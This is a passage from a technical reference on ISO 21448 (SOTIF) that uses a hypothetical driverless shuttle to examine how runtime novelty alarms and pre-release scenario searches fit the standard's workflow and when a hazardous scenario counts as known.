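# Runtime novelty alarms and pre-release scenario discovery under ISO 21448

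## The ISO 21448 workflow and where a novelty alarm enters it

ISO 21448 is an international standard for road vehicles that rely on sensors and software to interpret their surroundings, from cars with emergency braking systems to driverless cars. It covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. For example, a car's camera and software can both run without a fault, and the car may still brake for an obstacle that does not exist because the software has misread the image. Engineers call the subject SOTIF, short for safety of the intended functionality.

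The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition of ISO 21448 in June 2022. The full text, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), runs to 181 pages and costs 227 Swiss francs. ISO's free preview (2022) includes the scope, the definitions and the clause titles. Anyone without a copy has to rely on researchers who quote the clauses to learn what they require. A second edition is in preparation. The working-draft study for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* began on 3 July 2026, so the 2022 text is still current.

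Regulators also rely on ISO 21448. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) notes that UN Regulation 157, which governs the approval of automated lane keeping systems, requires assessors to be competent in the standard. German rules for driverless vehicles accept compliance with it as enough for a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

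### Hazards without a fault

The older standard ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning hazards from malfunctions such as a failed sensor or a software bug. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes the standard's unstated assumption that a system will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent. ISO 21448 covers cases where that assumption fails. For example, ISO 26262 applies if a loose camera cable freezes the picture, while ISO 21448 applies if the picture is fine but the software mistakes a road sign for a truck. ISO 21448 excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse of the vehicle, but includes foreseeable misuse and the work of a remote operator where it can lead to a hazard.

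ISO 21448 deals with functional insufficiencies rather than faults, and these come in two forms. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the developers wrote down, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody listed. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor with too short a range. Either can remain inactive for years until a specific condition of the driving scenario, called a triggering condition, activates it.

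ISO illustrates this with an automated emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead on a highway and brakes hard for some seconds. The triggering condition is whatever in the scene led to the misreading, such as a large sign that stands straight ahead where the road bends. It activates a performance insufficiency, here perception software that is not accurate enough. The resulting hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level is unneeded braking, and the hazard is that another car may run into the back of this one. If a car is following closely, the hazard and the situation together make a hazardous event. If that car's driver cannot stop in time, the resulting injuries are the harm. On an empty road, the same misreading might only frighten the people in the car.

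Whether an error leads to hazardous behaviour also depends on how long it lasts. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, describe the opposite error, in which a detector misses an obstacle. A miss in one camera frame may delay braking for a moment, which harder braking afterwards makes up for, but a miss that persists while the car approaches the obstacle ends in a collision. An error in a single image is therefore not yet hazardous behaviour, which matters for alarms that evaluate one image at a time.

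Assessors face an awkward gap in the vocabulary. Putze and colleagues found that neither standard defines "hazardous behaviour", although the definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency all use the term. They propose defining it as behaviour that can lead to a hazard, and defining a hazard simply as a potential source of harm. Their proposal is sensible, and a developer who adopts it should write it into the safety argument, since the sorting of scenarios described next depends on the same term.

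### The four scenario areas

A scenario, in ISO's sense, describes how a traffic situation unfolds over a stretch of time. A hazardous scenario is one that causes hazardous behaviour. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, set out how ISO 21448 sorts every relevant scenario into one of four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
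|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers can examine Area 2 case by case. Area 3 is harder because nobody can list the scenarios in it, so the argument about it has to rest on statistics from testing. A scenario's area also depends on the vehicle. A scenario that causes errors in one detector may be harmless to another, so a software update can move scenarios between areas even when nothing on the road has changed.

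The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, which also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how badly people get hurt. Suppose ten hazardous scenarios remain, all equally severe. Nine of them occur once per million kilometres each, and the tenth occurs a hundred times per million kilometres. Eliminating the nine removes 90% of the scenarios but only about 8% of the risk (9 events out of 109). Likewise, the number of strange scenes an alarm has picked up doesn't measure how much safer the vehicle has become.

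Older papers can mislead because the standard has changed since its provisional 2019 version. That version, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, labelled the areas "safe" and "unsafe" and set developers the goal of making Areas 2 and 3 small. Reichenbächer and colleagues report that the 2022 goals concern the probability that scenarios in those areas cause hazardous behaviour. Developers must finally argue that the residual risk, the risk left after all safety measures, is sufficiently low.

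### A shuttle with a novelty alarm

Some hazardous scenarios will stay unknown however long the search goes on, which is why developers add an alarm that works while the vehicle drives. The example here is a hypothetical driverless shuttle, built from ordinary parts, that carries passengers round a fixed loop of city streets. It runs in daylight, never in snow, at up to 25 km/h. These limits are part of its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to work. Nobody on board can take over, though a remote operator watches several shuttles from a control room. The shuttle is level 4 on ISO's 0-to-5 scale of driving automation, which means the system drives within a limited ODD and must also provide the fallback when something goes wrong. A forward camera feeds an object detector, a neural network that draws boxes around pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles.

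A novelty alarm, which researchers usually call out-of-distribution detection, runs alongside the detector. The simplest kind scores each image higher the less it resembles the images the developers used, and fires if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more novel images but also produces more false alarms.

There are many ways to compute the score. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) used a simple one for a camera system that finds the runway during landing. It fitted statistical distributions to the brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how much the pixel values vary) and amount of edges in the training images. A new image raises the alarm if any of its four values falls in the extreme tail, for example the outer 1%. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous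 Driving Datasets* (Henriksson and Berger) instead used a distance from the training data, on road images. Rejecting pixels far from the training data cut the classification risk drastically, but the system then classified fewer pixels.

An unfamiliar image can come from inside or outside the ODD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but may never have been learned by the model because it appears in only a few training images. For the shuttle, the same alarm may fire for snow, which would be outside the ODD, and for a man crossing the street behind a mattress, which would be inside it.

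Whether it fires and whether the input is hazardous are separate matters, which leaves four possible outcomes:

| | Hazardous input | Harmless input |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Caught: the detector misses the man behind the mattress, and the alarm fires | False alarm: a new mural on a wall looks strange, but the detector finds everyone in front of it |
| Silence | Missed: the detector overlooks a pedestrian in an ordinary street scene that resembles the training images | Correct silence: an ordinary street, handled well |

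The mural image is novel, so the alarm worked as designed, but for safety it is still a false alarm. The missed pedestrian is the opposite error, a hazard that raises no alarm, and this kind of error happens on real roads. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following a long articulated bus and drove into its rear half. The vehicle had detected the rear half, but its tracking system discarded it and tracked only the front half. The camera image probably contained little that would have raised a novelty score.

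Dario and colleagues measured all four outcomes on 2,212 synthetic images of runways that the detector had not met in training. They counted an image as dangerous if the detector made any error on it:

| Share of all images | Detector wrong | Detector right |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 4.1% | 15.0% |
| Silence | 16.1% | 64.8% |

The alarm fired on about 19% of the images. About 21% of those contained a detector error, compared with 20% of all images, so the alarm did hardly better than picking images at random. When the researchers added the mildest of three levels of random noise, the alarm caught every image on which the detector erred, but only because it fired on almost all images, including the 68% that the detector still handled correctly. The researchers deliberately chose a simple novelty score to illustrate the principle, and better ones exist. Still, the result on noisy images shows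 why a catch rate is nearly useless without the false alarm rate.

These figures also measure detector errors in an aviation task, not hazardous vehicle behaviour. Many misperceptions are harmless on the road, so *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) includes a separate test of whether a monitor intervenes only in hazardous situations. If the shuttle missed a pedestrian walking away on the far pavement, that would count as a detector error but would be harmless.

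### From specification to operation

No definition or clause title in ISO 21448 mentions novelty alarms, so developers have to work out where one belongs. Clauses 5 to 13 set out the normative work. According to Putze and colleagues, the binding "shall" statements appear only in each clause's objectives and are fairly abstract. A developer shows compliance by meeting those objectives and recording the proof in documents that ISO calls work products.

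Clause 5 covers specification and design. The developers describe what the shuttle should do, its ODD and its architecture, along with its known performance limits and the countermeasures. An alarm planned from the start is one of these countermeasures. Hodge and colleagues advise specifying at this stage the rate of correct detections it must achieve at a given rate of false alarms, and designing the architecture around what happens after it fires. An alarm that can neither trigger the brakes nor alert a person has no effect on the drive in progress. In ISO's vocabulary, the reaction is a fallback, in which the driver or the system either continues the driving task or brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside.

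In clause 6, the developers identify hazards and set acceptance criteria before they look for causes. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that a hazardous behaviour drops out of the analysis only if each hazard it can lead to is generally controllable or causes no harm. For every other hazardous behaviour, the developers must state how much residual risk is tolerable. In ISO's worked example for emergency braking, unintended braking must be no more likely than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. The benchmark, taken from traffic statistics, is the total distance all vehicles travel in a year divided by the number of rear-end collisions that year.

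The shuttle's failure to brake for a pedestrian stays in the analysis, but the alarm can add another hazard. If the shuttle brakes hard at every alarm, the mural now causes unneeded braking. Betschinske and colleagues list rear-end collisions and falling occupants among the hazards of unneeded braking, and shuttle passengers often stand. A developer who claims the alarm as a safety measure therefore has to count the harm from false alarms along with the benefit.

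In clause 7, the developers look for potential functional insufficiencies and the triggering conditions that could activate them, then judge whether the system's response is acceptable. ISO distinguishes an insufficiency that leads directly to hazardous behaviour (single-point) from one that does so only together with insufficiencies in other elements (multiple-point). By these definitions, an alarm with an effective response can turn the detector's inability to recognise the man behind the mattress from a single-point into a multiple-point insufficiency, since the shuttle now hits him only if the alarm or the response also fails. This helps only to the extent that the alarm and the detector do not fail on the same images. The alarm therefore needs a clause 7 analysis too, including a search for conditions that make both it and the detector fail.

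If the response is not acceptable, the developers change the design under clause 8. Its headings list system modification, functional restrictions, handing over authority and measures against misuse. A team that had no alarm might add one, or restrict the shuttle to streets where the problem does not arise, which is sometimes cheaper and more reliable. Handing over authority is of limited use here because nobody on board can take over, and control can pass only through the remote link. The developers add every change to the specification and restart the analysis from clause 5.

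Clause 9 covers the plan for testing. The developers choose methods and set validation targets, which are measurable values used to argue that the acceptance criteria are met. A target might be a distance driven without hazardous behaviour, with the required length determined statistically. The plan must also cover the relevant scenarios sufficiently, which for the shuttle means testing the alarm and its response as well as the detector.

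Clause 10 covers the known scenarios. Engineers verify sensing, planning and actuation separately, then the integrated system. On a test track, they can send a dummy with a mattress across the shuttle's path and record whether the alarm fires, how late, and where the vehicle stops. The residual risk from known hazardous scenarios is acceptable if their probability meets the validation targets.

Clause 11 covers the unknown hazardous scenarios. Its objective, as Reichenbächer and colleagues report it, is to show with enough confidence that the remaining risk from these scenarios meets the acceptance criteria from clause 6. Methods include long drives on real roads and systematic or random variation of scenario parameters. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of a simulated pedestrian braking system with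 out-of-distribution detection. In its account of the workflow, an unknown hazardous scenario found in validation becomes a known one, and if the remaining risk is too high, the developers go back and modify the function. During road drives, a novelty alarm can also mark moments in the recordings for engineers to review, although it does not fire on hazardous scenes that look familiar.

Under clause 12, reviewers examine the work products and the developers argue that they have achieved SOTIF. The review ends with a recommendation for or against release. If the developers claim credit for the alarm, they must support that claim in this review with evidence for the whole path from the camera image to the stopped vehicle.

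The 2019 forerunner ended at that point, and Clause 13, on the operation phase, was added in 2022. Before release, the developers must define a process for monitoring vehicles in the field, because new hazards or triggering conditions may be discovered and traffic rules may change. Reichenbächer and colleagues mention on-board recording of scenarios that set off an emergency reaction or led to a minimal risk condition. A roadside stop caused by the shuttle's alarm fits that description. Engineers can see from the log entry that an image scored above the threshold, but they still have to work out what in the street caused the score and whether the shuttle would have done anything dangerous without the alarm.

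## When a scenario counts as known

Reichenbächer and colleagues report that ISO 21448 requires an explicit evaluation for known scenarios and statistics for unknown ones. Developers therefore need to distinguish the two, but "known" is not among the 34 terms the standard defines. A team whose shuttle has logged a novelty alarm might claim that whatever triggered it is now known because the vehicle registered it.

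A scenario counts as known once the developing organisation can describe it well enough to reproduce it. A log entry from a novelty alarm doesn't make a scenario known; it is only a reason to start working on that description. An alarm and its response may still lower the risk of a scenario that stays unknown, but showing this takes different evidence from showing that the scenario is known.

### Who knows, what, and since when

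Some researchers use "unknown" from the vehicle's point of view. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) proposes that a vehicle should determine at all times whether engineers have tested it in its current scenario or an equivalent one. If not, it should fall back to a safe minimal function and record and report the untested scenario. In *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021) describe a monitor that makes this check by comparing each situation on the road with a store of situations tested during development. The monitor is part of a safety architecture called the dependability cage. "Unknown" here means that the current input has no match in the store.

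The four scenario areas concern what the developers know. A scenario in ISO's sense is a description that somebody has to write. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes hazard identification as moving a scenario from unknown and unsafe to known and unsafe, and hazard mitigation as then moving it to known and safe. A vehicle that flags an image has not identified or mitigated a hazard in this sense, because engineers do both.

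Knowledge can also go unshared within an organisation. Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, distinguish individuals' mental models from the codified models that an organisation writes down and shares. A remote operator who has twice watched the shuttle fail to respond to a pedestrian, and told nobody, knows something that the safety team doesn't. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, call knowledge that people have forgotten or ignored "unknown knowns". An assessor should therefore ask for a record, because other engineers can't use what one engineer has seen but not shared.

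Whether an insufficiency counts as known also depends on the date. In its notes on both kinds of functional insufficiency, ISO says they can be "known or unknown at a given point" in the system's lifecycle. Suppose the shuttle enters service in January with a detector that fails on mirrors. An alarm fires in March, and engineers reproduce the failure in May. The insufficiency existed from the first day but was still unknown in April, even though the image had been in the log for weeks.

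For a scenario to count as known, developers must have identified the combination of factors in it as well as each factor. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), which works from the standard's 2019 predecessor, traces an unknown critical scenario either to an unknown factor or to an unknown combination of known factors. For example, a team can have "pedestrian" and "reflective surface" in its catalogue and still never have considered a pedestrian carrying a reflective surface across the road.

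### Four stages, and a person with a mirror

The test below divides the path from alarm to solution into four stages, which this reference defines and ISO 21448 does not use.

| Stage | What has been achieved | Evidence an assessor can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Signalled | A novelty alarm fired | Log entry with image, score, threshold and software version |
| Described | Developers can state the scenario and reproduce it | Written scenario, and a repeat of the behaviour on a track or in simulation |
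| Evaluated | Developers have assessed its risk | Estimates of how often it occurs, what the vehicle does and how badly people could get hurt |
| Mitigated | Developers have verified a measure against it | Test results with the measure in place, on the current software |

A scenario becomes known once it has been described. This can happen without an alarm, for example when an engineer thinks of the scenario in a workshop before release.

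Suppose the shuttle is driving at 20 km/h when someone steps off the pavement carrying a large mirror that faces the shuttle. A camera pointed at a mirror records a reflection of the surroundings (Henley, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2022, *Detection and Mapping of Specular Surfaces Using Multibounce Lidar Returns*). The camera image therefore shows a piece of street where the person's torso should be, and the detector draws no box around the person. The alarm might well stay silent, because the training images are full of streets. Suppose it fires this time, so that the scenario is now signalled, and the person gets across unhurt.

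An engineer who opens the log will probably spot the mirror at once, but she won't yet know whether it raised the score. Sun glare on the glass or a tarpaulin on the scaffolding behind could also have done so. Her team therefore takes a dummy to a test track and places a mirror in front of it, then a matt board of the same size, then the mirror at other angles. If the detector finds the dummy behind the board but misses it behind the mirror, the reflection is probably the cause. Until the team has shown that the mirror can set off such a reaction, ISO's term for it is a "potential" triggering condition. The experiments also help the team describe the condition broadly enough to cover similar cases. "A pedestrian largely hidden by a surface that reflects the street" includes polished sheet metal, which a description limited to a woman with a wardrobe door on 3 March would leave out.

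To evaluate the scenario, the team needs both parts of ISO's definition of risk, the probability of harm and its severity. The probability depends on how often people carry mirrors across this loop and how often the glass faces the shuttle. The severity depends on how fast the shuttle is moving when it hits the dummy. The shuttle may not hit the dummy at all. If the software is still tracking the pedestrian from the moments before the mirror swung round, the shuttle brakes as usual and the scenario is known and harmless.

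Putze and colleagues quote two conditions from clause 7. The residual risk must be lower than the acceptance criteria, and there must be no known scenario that could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users. An unknown scenario only contributes to an overall rate, but if the shuttle hits the dummy, the scenario becomes known and the developers have to justify it individually, however rare it is. This gives a team under time pressure a reason to leave alarms unexamined, so an assessor should ask how many are waiting for analysis and how long they have waited.

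The team might mitigate the scenario by adding an ultrasonic sensor. Henley and colleagues mention earlier researchers who used one to find mirrors that laser scanners couldn't detect. The scenario counts as mitigated when track tests show that the shuttle stops in time at the speeds and angles the team claims. If the team later replaces the detector, the description stays valid, but the evaluation and the mitigation need checking again because they were done for the old software.

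### Can developers know a class without knowing its members?

A defender of the alarm could object that this test asks for too much, because developers often prepare for a kind of event without listing its instances. ISO gives a sensor blocked by ice as an example of a condition that needs a response. The shuttle's developers can specify "if the camera is blocked, stop" without listing ice, mud, wet leaves and plastic bags, and can test the response with a strip of tape. They can also foresee that some inputs will be unlike the training data, specify a response, and test it with objects deliberately kept out of training. The person with the mirror would then belong to a class the developers had provided for, even though nobody had thought of mirrors.

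The standard offers some support for this view. A use case, ISO's term for a suite of related scenarios, typically has an abstract description and no detailed list. A long engineering tradition also supports it. *Positivism in Newtonian Mechanics* (2024) quotes a design textbook that counts the "uncertainty as to the length of any list of uncertainties" among a designer's problems. Designers respond with a safety factor, which makes a part stronger than the calculated load requires. A single factor accounts for all the uncertainties together, so the designer does not have to describe each overload first. Where lives are at stake, the factor can be as high as 12.

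The comparison with the blocked camera fails because the two classes are defined differently. Engineers can define a blocked camera physically, as one whose sensor receives too little light. An input counts as "novel" if its score exceeds a threshold, and the developers choose both how to score inputs and where to set the threshold. If they retrain the model, the mirror may no longer count as novel, even though the mirror itself hasn't changed.

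Developers can't assign the class a single severity either, because it includes both a new mural on a wall and a hidden pedestrian. They can measure its frequency only in part. By counting alarms per thousand kilometres and reviewing a sample to see how many involved a hazard, they can learn a good deal about the inputs that set off the alarm, but they learn nothing about novel inputs that score as ordinary and don't set it off.

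Rausch and colleagues tested for this kind of silence using an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and redraw its training images. It flags a new image as novel if it redraws the image badly. Earlier researchers had trained one on handwritten digits and found that it flagged letters as novel. Rausch and colleagues suspected that this worked only because letters look so different from digits, so they trained on seven of the ten digits and used the other three, along with letters, as novel inputs. They set the novelty threshold at the 99th percentile of the redrawing errors on the training images. The ordinary autoencoder missed far more novel images than two versions they had redesigned around the meaning of the digits, and the better of these flagged every novel image in the experiment.

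That is encouraging for better alarms, though handwritten digits are very different from street scenes. The researchers could count the misses because they had withheld the three digits themselves, but nobody has a list of the scenarios missing from road data.

The inputs that the alarm flags are therefore not the same as the unknown hazardous area. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) comes close to equating them. It gives samples outside the training distribution as its example of "unsafe-unknown" and samples outside the operational design domain as its example of "unsafe-known". Snow is unlike the shuttle's training images, but the developers know about it and excluded it on purpose. The mural is also unlike those images, but it is harmless. The articulated bus that a robotaxi drove into probably looked ordinary to the camera.

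The argument from classes shows that developers can know that unfamiliar inputs will come and can verify that an alarm makes the shuttle stop. This is knowledge about the shuttle rather than about any particular scenario. The mirror scenario was unknown before March because nobody at the company could have staged it, estimated how often it occurs or said whether the alarm would fire on it. If engineers can state the boundary of a smaller class, such as "pedestrians behind reflective surfaces", the team can sample it, test it and count it as described.

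### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

Much of the disagreement arises because authors use the phrase "known unknown" to mean different things. Gansch and Adee, corporate researchers at the automotive supplier Bosch, offer the most useful framework for clarifying these meanings. They treat uncertainty as a lack of knowledge in the models that developers use, and explain its three types with an imaginary universe of two planets.

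*Aleatory uncertainty* is randomness within a model. If astronomers describe the planets only by the probability of finding each one in a given region, they can't say where a planet is now, and more data won't change that while they keep that model. For the shuttle, an example might be whether a pedestrian crosses in the next minute.

*Epistemic uncertainty* is a gap that the modellers are aware of. The astronomers know that treating planets as points is slightly wrong, because real planets are lumpy. The gap can also arise because they have estimated probabilities from a limited number of observations, in which case more observations will improve the estimates. The shuttle's developers have this kind of uncertainty if they have measured the detector's miss rate on only a few hundred cyclists. Gansch and Adee identify epistemic uncertainty with the known unknown.

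*Ontological uncertainty*, the unknown unknown, is complete ignorance of something relevant. For example, a third planet exists that nobody has included, and one day the other two move in a way that neither model allows. Gansch and Adee say the border with epistemic uncertainty is blurred, and suggest asking how surprised the modellers are by what they see. *Safe AI* (2022) links the idea to the standard's vocabulary by using the term for the specification insufficiencies that are inevitable in systems operating in an open context, such as public roads.

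Delseny and colleagues point out that a risk concerns a known event whose occurrence or consequences are uncertain. With an unknown unknown, the nature of the event itself is uncertain, so an engineer assessing risk has no defined event to assign a probability to.

Other authors draw the line elsewhere. For *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (2021), the unknowns are known if somebody knew beforehand which types of unfamiliar data to expect. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) applies the phrase to unlabelled examples that are similar enough to labelled ones to take over their labels. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) asks what the model is aware of, and treats a model that allows for classes outside its training set as dealing with known unknowns. The mirror changes category accordingly:

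| Source | What makes an unknown "known" | The mirror before the first incident |
|---|---|---|
| Gansch and Adee | Developers are aware of the gap | Unknown unknown, if nobody had thought of mirrors |
| *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* | Somebody expected this type of data | Unknown unknown, unless somebody had listed reflective objects |
| *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* | Labelled examples are similar enough | Unknown unknown |
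| *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* | The model allows for unfamiliar classes | Known unknown |

An engineer can write in good faith that the alarm "turns unknown unknowns into known unknowns", meaning that the software now allows for unfamiliar inputs. An assessor may read this as a claim that the developers have identified the gaps. It is better to define the phrase in a safety argument or leave it out.

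### Why Gansch and Adee doubt that tolerance is enough

Gansch and Adee adapt an older scheme for handling faults into four means of dealing with uncertainty. *Prevention* avoids it, for example through a simpler architecture or a smaller operational design domain. *Removal* reduces it through safety analysis during development or field observation during use. *Tolerance* lets the system handle what remains, for example through sensors with overlapping views or components that detect their own uncertainty. *Forecasting* estimates how much is left, which developers need for the release decision.

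The shuttle's alarm is a form of tolerance when it makes the vehicle stop, and it contributes to removal during use when engineers study its log and change the design.

The paper puts prevention first and accepts that a vehicle also needs tolerance, because prevention and removal cannot reduce uncertainty far enough in an open context. Yet it describes tolerance as "hardly able to cope" with ontological uncertainty, because developers can build only a limited amount of knowledge into the system. Removal during use is better suited, according to the paper, since it lets developers extend the model itself. In the planetary example, the astronomers have to add the third planet to their model, because measuring the first two more precisely will not help.

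Their worked example shows both the appeal of modelling the unknown and its limits. A camera system classifies objects as cars or pedestrians, and the analyst adds a third state, "unknown object". The assumed probabilities are 0.6 for a car, 0.3 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for an unknown object. The system reports nothing for 4.5% of cars and pedestrians and for 70% of unknown objects. Multiplying these out, about 4% of all objects are cars or pedestrians that the system misses (0.9 × 0.045) and 7% are unknown objects that it misses (0.1 × 0.7). Unknown objects are a tenth of the traffic and account for over 60% of the misses. (The figures are only illustrative, and the table's row for unknown objects adds up to 0.9 instead of 1.)

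To estimate the 0.1 for a real road, engineers could go through recordings and count everything that is neither a car nor a pedestrian, but by then they would have seen the objects and could describe them. For objects that have never appeared in a recording, the number is a guess. The state "unknown object" is useful because it reminds the analyst to allow for surprises, but it doesn't indicate what they will be.

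### A response that needs no recognition

The doubt about tolerance is strongest if the vehicle has to recognise something before it can respond properly, but for many obstacles it doesn't have to. A shuttle that brakes for anything solid in its path will stop for a sofa or a fallen branch, even if its developers never considered either.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a vehicle that has ordinary self-driving software, with neural networks, and a separate safety layer that uses lidar. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses. A simple geometric algorithm in the safety layer finds obstacles by looking for places where the measured surface rises too steeply to be road. The safety layer then checks whether the neural networks' detections cover each obstacle. If they don't cover one, and the vehicle could hit it before stopping, the safety layer brakes.

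Classifying obstacles is also provably unnecessary for avoiding a collision. A position outside every obstacle is a position outside the area they cover together, so the vehicle only needs the outline of that area.

The guarantee applies to stationary obstacles above a minimum height, as long as the vehicle drives slowly enough to stop within the distance at which the lidar reliably detects them. At speed v, with braking deceleration a and reaction time L, the stopping distance is vL + v²/(2a). If the shuttle brakes at 2 m/s² and reacts within 0.2 seconds, it needs about 13.4 metres to stop from 25 km/h (6.9 m/s). The developers would then have to show that the lidar reliably detects such obstacles at that distance plus a margin.

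Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 recorded clear-weather scenes from a public dataset by the robotaxi company Waymo. The scenes contained 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision, and an automatic check found that the algorithm had detected 7,402 of them. They inspected the remaining 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had missed none. In 153 cases the dataset's bounding box was too large or out of place, and in 10 the algorithm had split one vehicle into two. This is good evidence that the algorithm detects ordinary obstacles in good weather, but weaker evidence that it detects unusual ones, because the test could only count obstacles that somebody had labelled.

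The principle also works in practice. *ADAPT* (2025) describes a driverless forklift for construction sites. It detects arbitrary objects by grouping 3D points, and if an object is on a collision course, the forklift stops and waits for an operator. The forklift's detection system came from work that also led to a braking assistant for trams, which is now in commercial use.

Gansch and Adee's doubt is therefore too sweeping for solid obstacles. Here the developers replace a list of objects with a physical property the objects share, so the vehicle can cope with some things nobody described. They still need to know that property and its exceptions, and the mirror is one. Bansal and colleagues assume that every laser beam that hits a solid obstacle returns a strong enough signal, and they exclude extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces. A mirror sends very little light straight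 back, according to Henley and colleagues, and the lidar may instead place false copies of reflected objects behind the glass. The shuttle might therefore register open road. A small mirror would probably not hide the person, because their legs, hands and head still reflect light normally, but a mirror that reaches almost to the ground might.

A camera-based detector for "any object" has a similar weakness. The one in *Road Obstacle Detection based on Unknown Objectness Scores* (2024) can fail if it doesn't recognise an obstacle's pixels as belonging to an object, which could well happen when those pixels show a reflected street. Braking for anything solid also doesn't help when the hazard isn't a solid obstacle, such as an open manhole or a police officer's signal to keep away from a junction.

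Removal during use comes too late for the first person with a mirror, a weakness that Gansch and Adee don't discuss. It also depends on somebody finding out about the scenario, and an alarm that doesn't go off records nothing. The shuttle therefore needs tolerance to protect some people before the developers learn of the scenario, as well as removal to protect others afterwards.

However, the developers should not credit the novelty alarm with the success of lidar braking. The safety layer brakes because something is in the way and the neural networks have failed to detect it. It would brake for an ordinary car in that situation, and it would not respond to the mural. A novelty alarm would probably be triggered by the mural but not by the car.

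### "Is it known?" and "Is the risk lower?"

An alarm by itself shows only that one input, at one moment and with one version of the software, scored above a threshold. It does not show what caused the score or whether anyone was in danger.

A measure can lower the risk of a scenario that nobody has described. The simplest example is a lower speed limit. A shuttle limited to 15 km/h instead of 25 carries 36% of the kinetic energy (15² divided by 25²) and needs less distance to stop. Collisions with mirror carriers become less likely and less severe, as do collisions that nobody has imagined, but no scenario becomes known as a result. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) lists two general strategies that can work this way: excluding a hazard from the design and adding safety margins. A novelty alarm with an effective response could do the same for unknown scenarios in which it fires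 early enough.

A scenario can also become known without the risk falling. When the team finishes its track tests, the mirror scenario becomes known, but the people on the shuttle's route are only as safe as they were the day before. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of methods for generating test scenarios, states that minimising the number of unknown hazardous scenarios lowers the risk, which is true if the developers then address the scenarios they have found.

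Known and unknown scenarios therefore require different evidence. To show that a scenario is known, the developers produce its description and the record of its reproduction. To show that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough, they show that the likelihood of encountering one that leads to hazardous behaviour is "sufficiently small", a criterion that *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* quotes from the standard. They don't have to name any unknown scenarios to do this.

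This limits where a developer can claim the alarm's benefit. Putze and colleagues propose an upper bound on the probability of harm, calculated by summing the contributions of all identified combinations of triggering condition, hazardous behaviour and hazardous event. The bound holds only if harm arises in no other way. A combination involving a pedestrian behind a mirror adds nothing to the sum until somebody identifies it, so an alarm that protects the pedestrian before then cannot reduce the sum. The developer has to demonstrate that protection separately, with statistics from driving in which the alarm and its response were both active.

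## Searching for unknown hazardous scenarios before release

Before release, a team can search for hazardous scenarios through desk analysis, in simulation, on the road and in its own recordings. Starting with desk analysis makes sense because a mistake there does no harm, but each of the other methods can find scenarios that it misses.

### Analysis, experts and accident reports

Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021) explain in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* that ISO supplies a list of scenario factors as a starting point for clause 7 and suggests ways to analyse them. Cause tree analysis starts from an unwanted outcome, such as "the shuttle does not brake for a pedestrian", and works back to possible causes. System-theoretic process analysis looks for unsafe interactions between the parts of a system and its surroundings. Adee and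 colleagues point out that ISO's list is not exhaustive and that system-theoretic process analysis does not give quantitative results.

A team can also generate combinations mechanically. *Workflows for safety engineers*, from the vehicle simulation standards organisation ASAM, describes how. Engineers divide each condition in the ODD into classes, for example visibility up to 50 metres and from 50 to 150 metres, and then combine the classes. Ten conditions with four classes each give 4¹⁰ combinations, which is over a million, but these contain only 720 different pairs of classes, and a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) similarly combines each behaviour in a catalogue of 21 driving behaviours with the conditions of the ODD. Each combination gives a family of scenarios with pass/fail criteria.

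This kind of analysis is good at finding new combinations of listed factors, but it can't find a factor missing from the list. ASAM compares the ODD to an empty space that engineers still have to fill with objects, road users and their manoeuvres. If nobody enters "mirror" in the catalogue of objects, none of the million combinations will include a mirror.

Experts and accident reports can add missing factors. Reichenbächer and colleagues note that the standard lets developers draw on field experience and accident data, including records from in-vehicle data recorders. Accident reports have the advantage of describing scenarios that really happened. But human drivers caused most past accidents, and their weaknesses differ from those of a neural network. A driver would probably recognise a person behind a mirror by the feet underneath it, so this kind of scenario may never have led to a reported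 accident.

### Varied and adversarial simulation

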